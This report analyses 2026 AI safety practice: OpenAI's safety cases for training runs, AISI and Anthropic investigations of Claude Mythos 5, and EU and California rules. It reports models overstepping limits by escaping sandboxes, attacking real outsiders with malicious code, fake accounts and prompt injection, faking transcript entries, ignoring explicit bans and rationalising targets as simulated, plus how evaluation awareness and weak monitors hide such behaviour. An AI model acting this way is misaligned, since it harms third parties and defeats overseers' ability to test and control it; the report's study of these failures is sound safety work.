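A model in training can be more dangerous than a finished one. It runs code and uses tools before its safety training is complete, and evaluators often test it without the protections that customers get. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development, but only for Critical models. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools.

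The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before the models escaped. The executives told them that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

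On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This proposal covers far more than the 2025 rule because it applies whether or not anyone has rated the model Critical.

### What the training team has to show

The documentation covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, explains that the alignment training part deals with what a run might teach the model. The team reviews its training data with software and human reviewers, and adjusts its graders. It uses AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and it tracks evaluation awareness. These measures address a likely cause of the July attack, since earlier training had rewarded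 agents for getting around obstacles.

The isolation part covers the sandbox, the closed environment a model works in, and the research systems that host it. Red teamers have to keep attacking both. OpenAI also has to store transcripts of training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. This is a sensible precaution, because some of the July agents tried to fake entries in their transcripts. The monitors have to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

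Someone from outside the team that wrote the safety case then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. They include the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Individual vetoes are stricter than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), but a majority will only 50 percent of the time. But three executives who read the same document and want to meet the same launch date aren't independent. If they all tend to miss the same things, three vetoes are hardly better than one. The dissent report could help by giving them information missing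 from that document.

The leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must get enough access to check it.

The team also needs a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Bad effects can spread beyond the run, because developers use models to write training data and grade other models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants teams to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so they can undo its influence.

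After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find the cause. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times from the same point. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and planned improvements once the investigation ends.

### Which parts were in force

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. In September it expected the guidelines to change within weeks and was still writing a framework to turn them into rules. But some of the measures already existed, and others followed that autumn.

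| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required by August 18 |
| Pausing if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Expected of staff by August 18 |
| Dissent reports, vetoes and automatic pauses | OpenAI was putting them into effect in late September |
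| Training offline, with an automatic halt if a model reaches the internet | Announced on November 18 |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Pilot announced on November 16 |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |

Automatic pauses for unanswered alerts wouldn't have stopped the suspicious run in June, because staff did answer the alert. The 30-minute rule might have stopped it.

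The plan for invalidated safety cases would have mattered most when OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. The agents had taken over an internal service, which disproved a claim about the security of one piece of software and arguably also a broader claim that agents on separate tasks don't work together. OpenAI fixed the software, but if the broader claim had been written down, a dissenting reviewer could have asked what OpenAI had done about it.

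### Red-teaming the training environment

OpenAI paused training of its newest models around the day it published the guidelines. IT之家 links the pause to growing reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI then strengthened the environment where it trains and evaluates models. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, it also used a lot of computing power to have its strongest models attack the environment's barriers.

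The barriers were meant to keep a model inside its own machine, off the internet and out of contact with models on other tasks. The red-teaming agents found ways past all of them. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed frontier training.

In a safety case, each of these findings is a defeater for a claim about isolation. The claims about alignment and monitoring may still hold, but the argument now depends on them more. The same flaw could affect every run that uses the same kind of sandbox, which is why OpenAI's guidelines call for pausing all affected runs. After the repair, the team has to show that the old attack no longer works. It also needs attackers who know about the repair to search again, because, as with jailbreaks, blocking one method is little evidence that the next will fail.

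Red-teaming a training run is limited because the attackers are existing models, and the run may produce a model that is better at escaping. Astra broke far more of OpenAI's containment challenges than Sol did, so a safety case for training Astra that relied on attacks by Sol would have been much too optimistic. Developers can reduce this problem by pausing the run to test the barriers with the partly trained model, so it makes sense that OpenAI wants documentation before a run continues as well as before it starts.

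By November OpenAI could also stop its models faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts work if monitoring detects that a model got online. OpenAI can cut off the output of models in research systems within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Deciding to give that order can take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agents in the July attack averaged roughly 290 actions an hour, so an hour's delay could be serious. The automatic halt avoids this delay, but only when a model reaches the internet and the monitoring detects it.

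### What safety engineers object to

In March 2026, six months before OpenAI published its guidelines, Feakins and colleagues criticised AI researchers for concentrating on release. The guidelines address part of that criticism, but they apply only from reinforcement learning onward, after a company has chosen the model's design and finished pretraining.

Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider risks before development begins. For example, a design might perform better but make the model's chain of thought harder to read. A safety case that begins at reinforcement learning comes too late to influence that choice of design. An earlier review might not have prevented Astra's reasoning from revealing less than Sol's, though, because OpenAI hasn't established the cause.

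They also object to splitting the argument into separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others. The July attack supports this objection. The agents probably learned habits from rewards in ordinary training tasks, and those habits became dangerous in a hacking evaluation. If OpenAI writes one case for training and another for release, someone will have to check for risks that neither case covers.

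Their worked case covers two hazardous events. One is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. They approach both as a safety engineer would approach any hazard:

1. Identify the hazards and the events they could lead to.
2. Assess the risk of each one.
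3. Decide how to control and monitor it.
4. Set an acceptable level of risk.
5. Record all this formally and use it to build the safety argument.

Under this method, a developer worried about weapons knowledge could change the model's pretraining or later training long before a release evaluation. OpenAI would probably find the fourth step hardest, since its framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Deceptive alignment is difficult for any developer to assess, because a model that hides its aims will also do well on most tests of them.

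Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the 2024 template for cyber inability arguments. The template cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Developers could easily make the same mistake in a safety case for training. A report that red teamers failed to escape a sandbox is evidence that the sandbox is secure, but the developer still has to argue that they would have escaped if there had been a way out.

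More broadly, they argue that researchers recommend safety cases for AI partly because other industries have used them successfully. If AI developers adopt the name but leave out the methods, that success is no longer a reason to trust the resulting safety cases.

### Confirmation bias and claims nobody can disprove

A team that writes a safety case for its own training run starts with a conclusion in mind and will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues complain that a developer needs only one convincing case, after which "testing can stop".

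Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections describe safety cases done badly. In their field, people collect evidence about the risks of military equipment throughout its development and keep reassessing it until it goes out of service. OpenAI's plan to stop runs when a new finding undermines the safety case follows this principle, and the dissent report directly addresses confirmation bias. Whether the report works depends on how much time and access the dissenter gets. Someone with only two days and a copy of the finished document could find gaps in its reasoning but probably couldn't discover that a monitor had failed.

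Some claims are also hard to disprove. Suppose a team claims that its monitors catch nearly all serious misbehaviour. If it learns about misbehaviour only from those monitors, it will never see the cases they miss, and the claim will look true however bad the monitors are. Red teamers can test the claim by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch all of 100 independent examples, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 3 percent. But this estimate applies only to misbehaviour like the planted examples, and OpenAI's guidelines ask for reliable detection only of known kinds.

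Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better procedures will solve this. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He says reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to continue. He expects companies to carry on with dangerous work, "but now with a stamp of approval".

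Westover criticises a system in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's case for deploying a model doesn't convince them. OpenAI's guidelines avoid one of his objections because they also cover training, but they are weaker than that system in another way, since the people with vetoes work for OpenAI. He also worries that such rules discourage companies from running models on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking evaluations. OpenAI's stop rule could have a similar effect, because a training team that finds a serious flaw may lose weeks of work. This is a good reason for people outside the training team to do the red teaming.

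As a stopgap, Westover prefers regulation that doesn't depend on judging each model. For example, a law could bar companies from using an AI model for AI research until it is six months old. This would be easier to check than a safety case, but it would hold back safe and dangerous models alike. OpenAI's approach could in principle distinguish between them, if the evidence were good enough.

### Who can say no

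McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offers a practical test for vetoes. Someone controls a system only if they can notice when it goes badly wrong, object to the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what was done, and if they stand to lose something by failing to act. To make this checkable, a company must name a person, give a date and a number, and identify a stop that someone has used or tested. McKee also wants companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it.

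OpenAI's rules meet some of these conditions. The veto holders have identifiable jobs, and performance reviews give the leaders of a run something to lose. Outsiders could check the 35-second limit in a drill. The veto is harder to assess, and a record of how often leaders had used it and whether the run stopped would be better evidence than the rule itself.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn cast doubt on whether people at the company felt free to object. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that they were dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that they acted within the company's norms and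 that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if the fear is real, employees who worry about their jobs are likely to write milder dissent reports.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the same time. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company had thrived by trial and error. Bot Mutiny quotes him as adding that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Stopping a training run after a new finding is also trial and error, and it works only if the first failure is small enough to recover from.

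Outside review is the best way to address the worry about self-assessment. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues recommended that governments help develop independent reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announces a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their staff get a secure workspace on site and can talk to OpenAI employees. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should let assessors see much more than Apollo could in its three days with Astra. To match the system of outside auditors that Westover describes, the assessors would also need the power to stop a training run.

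McKee's history offers some support for starting with imperfect internal rules. Almost all of the 50 older control mechanisms in the study began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

### A proposal for shared limits

A company that stops its own training may lose ground to competitors that don't. In September, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On November 30, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and laboratories would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability.

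According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. This is a demanding first check because OpenAI's own monitoring became less informative with Astra. Korbak and colleagues would go further and have companies avoid any development that makes models harder to monitor, as long as safety depends on monitoring.

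To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions would lower it. Developers can measure perplexity during training with little extra computation, and without designing a new test each time models improve. Results from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories use the same text and divide it into words or pieces of words in the same way.

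Perplexity is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds, because a model can become much better at hacking without becoming better at predicting text. Sol and the similarly sized research model behind most of the July attack were trained differently, but a perplexity threshold might have put them at the same level. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity.

The proposal doesn't set the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Even so, a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a laboratory that failed, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". But someone must judge the demonstration, and safety engineers and critics of safety cases disagree about how much freedom that person should have.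 Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the argument has to suit the particular system. Westover fears that, without fixed rules, regulators or auditors will favour some companies over others.

Developers would also have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. The September guidelines give that power to senior leaders within OpenAI, but a competitor has little reason to stop its own training based on their judgement.

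## Arguing from a model's behaviour: Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2

Anthropic can't credibly argue that its strongest models are unable to do serious damage with a computer, so part of its safety argument is about how they tend to behave. It has to show that a model with the chance to steal a password or attack a stranger's systems will very rarely do so. In July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a test at AISI produced strong evidence against that claim for Claude Mythos 5.

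### The July test

From July 25 to 28, AISI gave several models hacking exercises in simulated networks. It deliberately left the internet open, as it usually did, and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

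In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real software project that had nothing to do with the exercise, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no real-world harm.

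Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it really believed they were characters in the exercise, the main fault was in AISI's set-up, and better isolation would fix most of the problem. AISI's researchers tested this explanation.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

Models working on long tasks periodically summarise what they have done and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary Mythos 5 wrote just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Some copies of Mythos 5 continued the task from the edited summary, in a simulation without internet access. Others got the same summary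 and a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its actions didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, though the researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked far better than even all 16 clarifications, much as it did with GPT-6 Astra. But 12 percent is a high rate of ignoring a ban, and with only 25 runs the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

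This is a problem for any developer who assesses a model by interviewing it. Judging by its answers, Mythos 5 understood the limits of the exercise. Five of the six other models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked after saying, based on the same information, that attacking would hurt someone. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

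The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers to that question, Mythos 5 cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have such files too. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the situation was fake.

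None of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. The one-sidedness alone isn't decisive, because they compiled the list from answers they had already seen. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did. This is stronger evidence, because the less capable models should have given more if the cause were simply a lack of ability.

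### Anthropic's own investigations

Anthropic found much the same thing in a different set of incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, and described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September it withdrew that description, saying it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

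The most serious of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task around it, these copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. This is probably the best sign of biased reasoning, because only the task had been removed. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence became unambiguous.

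In its October assessment of the AISI test, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Two weeks earlier, on October 9, it had published a review of unintended actions Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, but the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

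### Did the newer models improve?

AISI used the incident to build a broader test of 100 simulated hacking exercises, and ran a version of it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
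| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The models also had different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5 and its successors mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Many of its harmless runs were therefore failed attempts, and a more capable model with the same tendencies would attack more often. GPT-5.5's zero attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's for the same reason.

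Anthropic also tested the models in its own imitation of the incidents, a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and found a smaller improvement than the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two tests count different things, and in Anthropic's the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3 percent in one test and about 30 percent in the other, so neither figure should be treated as its general rate of misbehaviour.

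XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about what caused the improvement. In September, Anthropic attributed it to updated training. AISI thinks the newer models may instead have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often.

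### From the incidents to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, a little over three months after the AISI test. Several changes made in between were clearly responses to these incidents, but it is uncertain whether any changes to training were.

| Change | Connection to the incidents |
|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment raised from "very low" to "low" | Anthropic cites the incidents as the reason |
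| New pre-release tests, including the exercise with no permitted solution | Anthropic built them to cover the incidents |
| A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person | Announced on August 31, with other measures that followed the incidents |
| No live internet in internal evaluations | Announced with the October review |
| More alignment training and removal of tasks that reward bad behaviour | Anthropic stepped up both, but their effect on Mythos 5.2 is unclear |

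Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. When the company experimented with adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a held-out test. This is evidence that such training helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement in the released models came from that training, or that the July findings prompted it.

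The timing suggests that some of the improvement did not come from those findings. Opus 5 was already in public use in August, so AISI's test at the end of July probably came too late to affect its training much. Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. There was more time to apply the findings to Mythos 5.2, but most of the measured improvement had already happened by then.

### What "low" rests on

Mythos 5.2 kept the "low" rating that Anthropic adopted in August, which is worse than the rating it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the new model, although he calls such ratings "ultimately" a "function of vibes".

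The clearest number in favour of Mythos 5.2 comes from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was hardly any better than its immediate predecessor, Opus 5.5, which was released in September and had a rate of 3.3 percent.

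A twelvefold reduction since June is a big improvement, but 3.1 percent isn't rare for a model that works on huge numbers of tasks. An agent with that rate would have about a 96 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 independent situations like those in the test (1 − 0.969^100). Such situations are less common in ordinary work, and using a password the agent happens to find is usually far from catastrophic. Anthropic's rating is about catastrophes, so the 3.1 percent is only one input.

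### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is the main reason to doubt all of this evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, or act any differently. But if suspicion makes it more careful, its test results show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. That would hide how the model tends to behave, much as sandbagging hides its capabilities, even if the model had no intention to deceive.

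A rough calculation shows how much evidence this could remove. Suppose a model completes 300 independent runs without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its failure rate in that test is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the model suspected a test in 96 percent of those runs, only 12 runs show how it acts when it doesn't suspect one. At the same confidence level, 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. A developer would need about 7,500 runs in total to lower that limit to 1 percent.

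Even that is optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The 12 unsuspecting runs may also be unusual, for example because the scenario was too simple to tempt the model much.

Anthropic checks the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. An investigating program with access to that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test seems to have shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. He complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

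The complaint is fair, because if awareness affected choices in more than two fifths of the audit, readers need to know whether those choices were better than the rest. Comparing runs where the model was suspicious with the other runs would not be enough, since the most tempting scenarios may also raise the most suspicion. A better experiment would vary the clues that raise suspicion while keeping the temptation the same, roughly as AISI did when it changed the facts in its replays.

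Researchers also try to make tests more realistic, for instance by starting from transcripts of real work, but this has become hard. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main replay analysis. Cutting evaluations off from the live internet protects outsiders but may make the problem worse, because testers must replace real websites with imitations that a capable model may recognise.

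Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Astra might have been more careful with real people, but Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because models in the real incidents also said that their targets were simulated. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A model that attacks only when it believes nothing is at stake could therefore still harm real people.

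### What else supports the argument

Behaviour in tests is only part of Anthropic's argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about does little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is "more prevalent than we believe".

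Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and is still unknown to the company. This is the claim most exposed to evaluation awareness. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. Experience with earlier models depends partly on whether a model recognises tests, though the analysis of training does not. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

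A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can produce misleading evidence without any skill at deception, so arguments about deception don't remove the problem either. Anthropic may well have been right when it argued in April that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at deceiving to invalidate the evidence about it, but that argument doesn't rule out misleading evidence of this kind.

The evidence for the safeguards is stronger, though uneven. Anthropic checked whether its current defences would have caught its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three main cases, but Mythos 5 customers don't get those classifiers. Another monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's biased reasoning that the targets were simulated, which overcame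 its own restraint, also convinced the monitor.

A model is less likely to suspect a test during real work, so records of that work avoid some of these difficulties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for it. The institute wants developers to rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work, and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about.

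That search is reassuring about large failures, but an earlier, narrower search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one of the four incidents. Smaller failures can go unnoticed for longer. According to Fortune, the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip two months after it arrived, a delay they called "unacceptable".

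## What law and company rules require a developer to show

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. When OpenAI released Astra and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, each company decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. The law mostly governs how a developer reaches that decision, what it writes down and whom it tells.

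### Binding duties and voluntary promises

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, throughout a model's life. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security for these models. A developer can sign the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer that doesn't sign must still comply and needs another way to prove it.

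California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is binding too, but it leaves much of the content to the companies. A large developer must publish a safety framework that also covers its internal use of models. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million each time it violates that framework, so the company's own promises become legal duties. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

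However, a $1 million fine is only 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may also have an incentive to keep their commitments vague, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

Companies can also choose which document the state holds them to. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is its new Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework it used to rate Astra. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model, but the Frontier Governance Framework contains a firm ban only on deployment. It is therefore uncertain whether California could fine OpenAI for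 breaking its promise to halt development.

### What a developer has to show, and when

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a developer that wants to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, but it sets out the legal requirements as a schedule a developer can use. The table combines METR's reading of the code with the main duties under SB 53.

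| Stage | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | A framework for the EU's AI Office, reviewed at least yearly | A public framework, reviewed at least yearly |
| Training | Risk assessment from the start of pretraining, with lighter tests along the way | The framework has to cover internal use |
| Release | A full risk assessment, outside evaluators, a decision that the risk is acceptable, and a model report | A public transparency report |
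| After release | A new assessment after any material change, and every six months for the most capable models | Summaries for the state of the risks from internal use |
| Serious incident | A report, with a deadline that depends on severity | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |

The central step in the EU process is deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. Every developer must consider four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer sets its own risk levels in advance, compares its test results with them, allows a margin for uncertainty and makes the decision itself. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

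Outside evaluators should get the most capable versions of the model, versions with minimal safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. A developer can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. That exemption makes sense for a small update, but Astra presumably wouldn't qualify because it can do much more than Sol.

### How OpenAI maps its practice onto both laws

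OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. One report on each model serves as both the EU's model report and California's transparency report. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in Europe, and its board oversees the risks there. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on May 28, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

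The legal definition of catastrophe covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal definition but not the framework's.

The capability levels, however, are partly the same. The top tier for hacking repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and the middle tier for biology repeats the definition of High. OpenAI also commits to treating the result of any single effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, because better tools may reveal more later.

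For each model, OpenAI has to document in a report why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is close to a safety case that lists its defeaters in advance. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification for a model sold in the EU, it must reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate. A serious incident or further training that makes the model more capable could trigger this. Otherwise, OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it doesn't have to update them if it plans to release a better model within a month.

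A new universal jailbreak could undermine a justification that relied on safeguards. But the public framework doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how serious a jailbreak would have to be to do so. OpenAI writes that it "may" ask independent experts for input. This is weaker than METR's version, in which the developer gives outside evaluators access unless an exemption applies.

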